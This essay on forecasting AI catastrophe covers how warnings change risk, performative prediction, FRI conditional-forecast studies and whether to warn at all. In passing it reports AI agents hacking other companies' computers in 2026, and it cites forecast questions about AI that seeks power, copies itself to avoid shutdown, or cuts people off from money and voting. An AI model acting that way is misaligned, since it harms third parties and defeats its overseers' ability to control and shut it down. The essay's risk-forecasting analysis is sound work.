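A forecast should count every response that people may make, in proportion to how likely it is, and include the harm it could do as well as the good. Suppose a forecaster lists the possible responses to a warning, including no response at all, so that exactly one item on the list will happen. The overall risk is then

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(response) × P(catastrophe given that response)

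where Σ means adding up the results for everything on the list.

For example, suppose the risk is 20% if nobody responds. Somebody is certain to respond, with a 60% chance of cutting the risk to 10% and a 40% chance of raising it to 35%. The overall risk is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 35%, or 20%. A forecaster who counts only the helpful response would say 10%. Ignoring responses altogether would give the correct 20%, but only because the expected help and harm happen to cancel out in this example.

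The response in this example is more likely to help than to harm, but on average it doesn't change the risk, because it adds 15 percentage points if it harms and removes only 10 if it helps.

### What it is worth to know the sign

Even if the forecast is 20% with or without a response, the response matters a great deal to anyone who can find out whether it will help or harm. If people could recognize a harmful response and stop it, the risk in that case would return to 20%, and the overall risk would be 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20%, or 14%.

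Imperfect judgement would still help. Suppose a panel of experts is right 80% of the time about whether a response will help or harm, and people stop whatever the panel calls harmful. They would then stop most of the harmful responses and a few of the helpful ones, and the risk would fall from 20% to 16.4%. If the panel were right only half the time, the risk would stay at 20%.

Recognizing that a response is harmful helps only if someone can stop it. American officials continued the Manhattan Project and the missile build-up after learning that their fears were mistaken. A new AI lab is hard to close once it has customers and investors. Learning whether a response helps or harms is therefore most useful early, before many people's jobs depend on the response.

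### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A public forecast is a kind of warning, so it may change the risk it describes. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton gave the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe a rumour that it is about to fail. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Schubert observed that forecasts of disaster can also be self-defeating.

In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about economic forecasts, showed that a forecast can often be accurate even when people react to it. The forecaster has to know how people will react, and then find a number that will still be correct after they do. A reader of *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* made the same point in a comment, adding that such a number must exist if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast.

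Suppose a forecaster announces a risk of p, and the public responds well, so that the true risk becomes 0.30 − 0.4p. The announcement is correct if p = 0.30 − 0.4p, which gives about 21%. If the public instead responds badly, for instance by racing to build AI, and the true risk becomes 0.10 + 0.5p, the correct announcement is 20%. The two forecasts are almost the same, but announcing a higher risk would lower the true risk in the first case and raise it in the second.

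| Announced risk | True risk if the public responds well | True risk if the public responds badly |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 10% |
| 20% | 22% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% | 35% |

A forecaster who could be sure that the public would respond well might be tempted to exaggerate, since announcing 50% would cut the true risk to 10%. But the same exaggeration would raise the risk to 35% if the public responded badly. People would also stop listening to a forecaster whose numbers kept turning out too high, so the formula would not stay the same for long. (It cannot hold for very large announcements anyway, since announcing 80% would make the risk negative.)

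Sometimes every possible forecast would be wrong if announced. Suppose a government will act only if the announced risk is at least 20%, and the true risk is 5% if it acts and 30% if it doesn't. Announcing a risk of 20% or more then makes the true risk 5%, while announcing a lower figure makes it 30%.

Since 2020 machine learning researchers have studied a similar problem called "performative prediction". A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank keeps updating its predictions to fit the results, they settle down as long as people's reactions are weak enough. In the example of a public that responds well, a forecaster who started at 30% would find that the true risk was 18%, then announce 18% and find that it was 22.8%, and gradually approach 21%. If people reacted more strongly, so that the true risk were 0.50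 − 1.5p, the correct forecast would be 20%, but a forecaster who started at 22% would move to 17%, then to 24.5%, and swing further away each time.

A bank can learn from thousands of loans how borrowers react, but nobody can repeatedly announce a risk of extinction and observe how the true risk changes, so for AI the formula itself is a guess.

### Forecasts with an "if" in them

A conditional forecast avoids this problem. A forecaster can put the risk at 30% if the government does nothing and 5% if it acts, and both numbers can be right whatever the government then does. The essay on self-defeating predictions suggests that unstated conditions might also explain part of the disagreement about AI, because people who give very different numbers may be assuming different responses.

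The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has tested something close to this. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, who have an excellent record of forecasting events over a year or two. In April and May 2023, the participants spent eight weeks debating and forecasting how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. At the end, the median forecast was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

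Participants also estimated how likely various events were by 2030, and what the risk would be if each event happened. From these answers, the researchers calculated the risk each person implicitly assigned if the event did not happen. For example, someone who puts the overall risk at 20%, the chance of an event at 35%, and the risk given the event at 28% must think the risk without the event is (20% − 0.35 × 28%)/0.65, or 15.7%. The table shows the concerned group's median answers for several possible responses to AI, and for a war that could result from rivalry.

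| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | 5% | 9% | 22% |
| Reduction in AI investment | 12% | 10% | 26% |
| AI regulation | 36% | 18% | 28% |
| International AI safety body that includes the US and China | 25% | 17% | 22% |
| US law requiring tests before deployment | 80% | 21% | 21% |
| High public concern | 5% | 25% | 21% |
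| AI becomes a partisan issue in the US | 20% | 30% | 17% |
| War between major powers | 11.5% | 40% | 19% |

The concerned participants associated a pause with much lower risk and party conflict over AI with higher risk. But these figures are medians from a small group, and the median in each column can be a different person's answer. When the researchers calculated how much each participant would learn from the question about party conflict, the median was zero, so most of the gap for that question may come from comparing different people.

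The sceptics hardly changed their forecasts for any of these responses. Given a six-month pause, they put the risk at 0.09% instead of 0.10%. Unstated assumptions about the next few years therefore explain little of the disagreement. The answer to one of the study's best questions, whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, would close only about 5% of the gap. Assumptions about the more distant future may explain more. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists the two groups' different expectations about how well society will respond as one of four main reasons for their disagreement.

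The study also produced some direct evidence for Schubert's view. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts during the project, and three of them gave society's response as a reason. GPT-4 had just come out, politicians and the public were starting to pay attention, and many leading figures had signed a public statement about the danger. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown now seemed more likely. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking more about regulation, and admitted, "I did not really include this as part of my original model." This participant had been chosen for knowing the subject well, but had still shown sleepwalk bias. None of the three mentioned that the same attention might also bring in more money and competitors, which it did.

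#### Why a helpful response can look harmful

A conditional forecast does not show how a response changes the risk. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out dangerous or mild, and regulation cuts the risk by a quarter in either case, from 40% to 30% if AI is dangerous and from 4% to 3% if it is mild. Suppose also that governments are more likely to regulate dangerous AI (80%) than mild AI (20%). If they regulate, the risk is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 3%, or 24.6%. If they don't, the risk is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 4%, or 11.2%. The risk is more than twice as high when governments regulate, even though regulation reduces it in both cases, because they regulate mostly when AI is dangerous.

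Anyone who wants only the overall risk can still put these numbers into the sum, which gives 17.9%. To find out whether regulation raises or lowers risk, a forecaster has to compare the same world with and without it. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that their question could be read either way. They believe most participants treated each event as a clue about what kind of world they would be in, so the figures in the table do not show which responses the group thought would help.

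"Warning shots", accidents that reveal a danger before it becomes overwhelming, are especially hard to interpret because they suggest that AI is dangerous but may also persuade people to act. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about two AI disasters, the second deadlier than the first. In forecasts that took about ten minutes, the concerned group's median risk was 37% if this happened and 23% if it didn't. When participants spent about an hour on a similar question, the figures were 17% and 23%. The disasters were associated with higher risk in the shorter forecasts and lower risk in the longer ones, perhaps because people who had more time thought about how the world would respond. But the wording had also changed, and the researchers did not design the comparison to test this explanation.

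### Conditional trees

In another FRI project, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the events that would be most informative about the risk from AI. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, asking each to name events that would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Each person could then name later events that would matter if an earlier one had happened, which produced a branching tree. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the outcome.

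They ranked the questions by "value of information", which measures how far the answer would move a person's forecast on average. An event scores low if it almost certainly won't happen, however much it would change the forecast, or if it is likely but wouldn't change the forecast. A score of 100% means the answer would settle whether the catastrophe happens. For the person in the earlier example, whose forecast would go from 20% to either 28% or 15.7%, the question scores about 2%. Whether the response in the opening example will help or harm scores about 9%. That is higher than the score of any question the superforecasters rated in this study, but only because the invented response has such large effects.

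Eight superforecasters and 11 experts answered some of the questions. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% and the experts at 17%. The table shows how likely each group thought some of the events were, and how many times higher the risk would be if they happened.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does not noticeably reduce the danger (by 2050) | 6% likely, 23 times the risk | Not asked |
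| AI systems cut many people off from their money, from voting or from travel (by 2030) | 16% likely, 13 times | 37% likely, 1.9 times |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI that has sought power (by 2050) | 38% likely, 2.4 times | 54% likely, 1.4 times |
| Heavy spending on AI, with alignment still very difficult and too little political attention to safety (by 2070) | 38% likely, 1.3 times | 19% likely, 4.2 times |
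| AI arms race, or a very rich industry that no company dominates (by 2030) | 39% likely, 1.0 times | 38% likely, 1.1 times |

The superforecasters' most informative question combined a disaster with a failed response. This fits the idea that responses matter, but the study had no question about a disaster followed by a good response, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the failure. The averages also depend heavily on a few people. One superforecaster thought the event in the second row would make extinction 100 times as likely, while most of the others would have changed their forecasts far less.

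Neither group changed its forecast much in the last row, which is surprising because many people fear that a race will make AI more dangerous. One explanation is that the question covered two situations. The answer would be yes if the United States and China were spending heavily and not cooperating, or if private investors were spending heavily and no company was dominant. Someone who feared the first situation might find the second reassuring. Only four experts answered, so the result is weak evidence that races are harmless.

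A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why experts thought extinction was more likely after a warning shot, since a shock might push politicians to act. The researchers replied that very few experts had answered, and that people might not react strongly when AI interferes with bank accounts or voting but kills nobody. They added that the concerned group in the earlier study expected deadlier warning shots to be associated with lower risk. That was true of the one-hour forecasts but not the ten-minute ones.

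In 2026, OpenAI came close to the event in the third row when its agents hacked other companies' computers and it paused some of its training. A forecaster who mechanically applied the superforecasters' figure would have more than doubled their estimate of the risk. But the incident led to better monitoring and to outside assessors, which probably made AI safer than if the same agents had existed and nobody had noticed.

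#### Combining several responses

A government can regulate its labs and race with a rival at the same time, so a forecaster who wants to use the sum has to list combinations of responses. McCaslin and colleagues did this with four of the most informative questions, which gave 16 combinations. Seven superforecasters estimated the probability of each combination and the risk if it occurred. The estimated risk was 10.7 times the average if all four bad events happened and 0.3 times the average if none did.

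The exercise may also have led two of the seven to roughly quadruple their estimates of the overall risk, although events in the intervening months could explain the change. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of questions on a public forecasting website, lets anyone forecast the chance of extinction if each of four events from the study does or does not happen.

The number of combinations doubles with each new event, so ten events would need 1,024 forecasts. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that this is too many for people but not for AI. The best AI forecasters now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. But they did significantly worse on conditional questions when FRI tested them about a year earlier, and the experts Alexander spoke to thought they were still behind the best people.

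With enough combinations, forecasts might even isolate the effect of a response by holding everything else constant, including how dangerous AI had turned out to be. FRI is using Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilization, to test whether AI can make such forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what happens, which they can't do in the real world. But skill at predicting a game with fixed rules may not carry over to predicting how the Chinese government or a group of investors will react to a warning.

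### Have forecasters missed responses that speed AI up?

Schubert thinks forecasters underestimate what people will do to prevent a disaster. They could also underestimate what people will do to build the dangerous technology, and recent AI forecasts give some reason to suspect this. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only company leaders mostly overestimated it, by a small margin.

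Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

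Forecasters also underestimated how much money AI would make. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought wildly aggressive, did overestimate the overall pace of AI, as events moved at only 70–90% of the speed it described. But it still underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

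Todd's explanation of his own errors counts against the idea that forecasters missed a response. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue, so he guessed a speed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise, since going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. These mistakes concern trends in the technology, and he could have made both without overlooking what investors or governments would do.

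Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close to the actual results. Forecasters expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath and the result was 40.7%, but they underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. Todd writes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth so far, and that his own revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out too high.

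If forecasters had predicted both how much companies would spend and how capable AI would be at each level of spending, these conditional forecasts could show which prediction was wrong. If they were right about capability at the actual level of spending, their mistake was about how much companies would choose to spend. Todd's comparison does not separate errors about spending from errors about capability.

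Even if forecasters did miss a response, it may not have been a response to warnings. Customers bought AI because it was useful, and investors followed the customers. Faster progress makes it more important to ask how people respond to AI, but it is not evidence that the people who warned about AI caused the speedup.

### Is an unknown sign a reason to stop warning?

If nobody knows whether a warning will help or harm, a careful person may wonder whether to say nothing. In her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of ignorance about an action's effects, and they have different implications for that decision.

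*Simple cluelessness* is not knowing what effects an action will have and having no particular reason to expect good or bad ones. A commuter who stops to read a warning about AI may miss a train and meet somebody who later starts a war, or somebody who later prevents one. Neither is more likely, so these possibilities cancel out and whoever wrote the warning can ignore them.

*Complex cluelessness* arises when there are specific reasons to expect an action to help and specific reasons to expect it to harm, but no clear way to weigh them. Most of the uncertainty about AI warnings is of this kind. For example, a warning may lead to safety tests, but it may also lead someone to start another AI lab. These effects don't necessarily cancel out just because their net effect is hard to estimate.

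#### Ranges instead of single numbers

Some philosophers think a person in this position should not rely on a single probability. In the opening example, someone might only be able to say that the chance of a helpful response is between 50% and 70%. The overall risk is then between 17.5% and 22.5%, compared with 20% if nobody responds.

One argument for using a range is that a small improvement doesn't settle whether to warn. Suppose the author finds a better wording that reduces the risk after a harmful response from 35% to 34.5%. If someone is sure the chance of a helpful response is exactly 60%, the overall risk falls to 19.8%, and warning becomes the better choice. Most people who were torn before would still be torn, which suggests that their estimate was never as precise as 60%. With the range, the overall risk is still between about 17% and 22%, so the better choice remains unclear.

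A range may not be enough to decide what to do. A person who judges each choice by its worst figure would stay silent, since 22.5% is worse than 20%, while a person who judges by the best figure would speak. Someone who acts only when every figure in the range favors the same choice gets no answer. The ends of the range are also about as hard to justify as a single number. But a range does show how much depends on the guess, and therefore how useful it would be to learn more before speaking.

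#### Rare but very large harms

*Counterproductive Altruism: The Other Heavy Tail* (2020), by Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea, gives another reason for caution. Effective altruists often argue that the best charities do many times more good than typical ones. Kokotajlo and Oprea replied that the same reasons suggest the worst efforts may do many times more harm than ordinary failures, since a project that can help the whole world can usually harm it too.

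A good record may be misleading if one harmful warning can outweigh many helpful ones. Suppose nine warnings each cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and a tenth raises it by 2 points by drawing in a reckless new competitor. Nine of the ten warnings helped, but all ten together raised the risk by 1.1 points. Someone who studied a few typical warnings would probably miss the harmful one.

The argument is a good reason to look hard for ways a warning could lead to disaster before giving it. It does not show that the average warning does harm, because warnings could also bring very large benefits. A single warning that led to a working agreement between the United States and China could outweigh many failures. Kokotajlo does not seem to have taken the argument as a reason for silence, since he later risked a fortune in OpenAI stock to keep his right to criticize the company.

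#### Silence has effects too

The strongest objection to silence is that nobody knows whether it will help or harm either. In the opening example the risk is 20% if nobody responds, but one person's silence doesn't guarantee that nobody else will respond. Somebody else may give a cruder warning, or officials may hear about AI only from companies that want to sell it. If Molina and Rowland had kept quiet about the ozone layer, governments would probably have acted later.

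One person's silence also matters less now that the subject is so well known. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic after Jacob Coxon's resignation, when millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction. After that, a researcher could not keep the idea from investors or rival governments by staying quiet. Another general warning might also add little, since most people who would react to the idea had already heard it.

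In practice, a person can usually decide what to say and whom to tell, as well as whether to speak. The table uses invented numbers to compare four choices. As before, the risk is 20% without a response, 10% after a helpful one and 35% after a harmful one.

| Choice | No response | Helpful response | Harmful response | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public warning | 0% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
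| Public warning that asks for a specific safety rule | 0% | 75% | 25% | 16.25% |
| Private briefing for officials | 50% | 40% | 10% | 17.5% |
| Silence, with a 50% chance that somebody else gives a cruder warning | 50% | 25% | 25% | 21.25% |

Here the general warning makes no difference on average, a more specific one helps, and silence is the worst choice. This ranking depends on the numbers. If the cruder warning were unlikely, for example, silence would be about as good as the general warning. Doubts about one way of warning therefore don't necessarily apply to the others.

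The choice of content depends on which part of a warning people are likely to act on, since the part about AI's power encourages racing and the part about accidents discourages it. Naming a rule or a test also gives worried readers an alternative to starting a lab. But writers cannot stop people from quoting only half of what they say. Many readers of Aschenbrenner's essays remembered the race with China, although the essays also discussed the loss of control at length.

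The research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) asked what hazards AI forecasts create and how to decide whether to share them. Sharing a warning privately keeps the idea from terrorists and most investors, and lets the author correct misunderstandings. But several of the warnings that may have backfired were private. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt, and Hassabis told Musk about the danger over lunch. Each was talking to someone who had the means to build what he feared, and nobody else was there to object.

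A public warning reaches people who may misuse it, but it also reaches critics, voters and rival experts who can point out a bad response in time to stop it. A private warning reaches fewer people in both groups. Before giving either, it makes sense to ask what the audience could do if it believed only the claims about how powerful AI is, and whether anyone could undo what it did.
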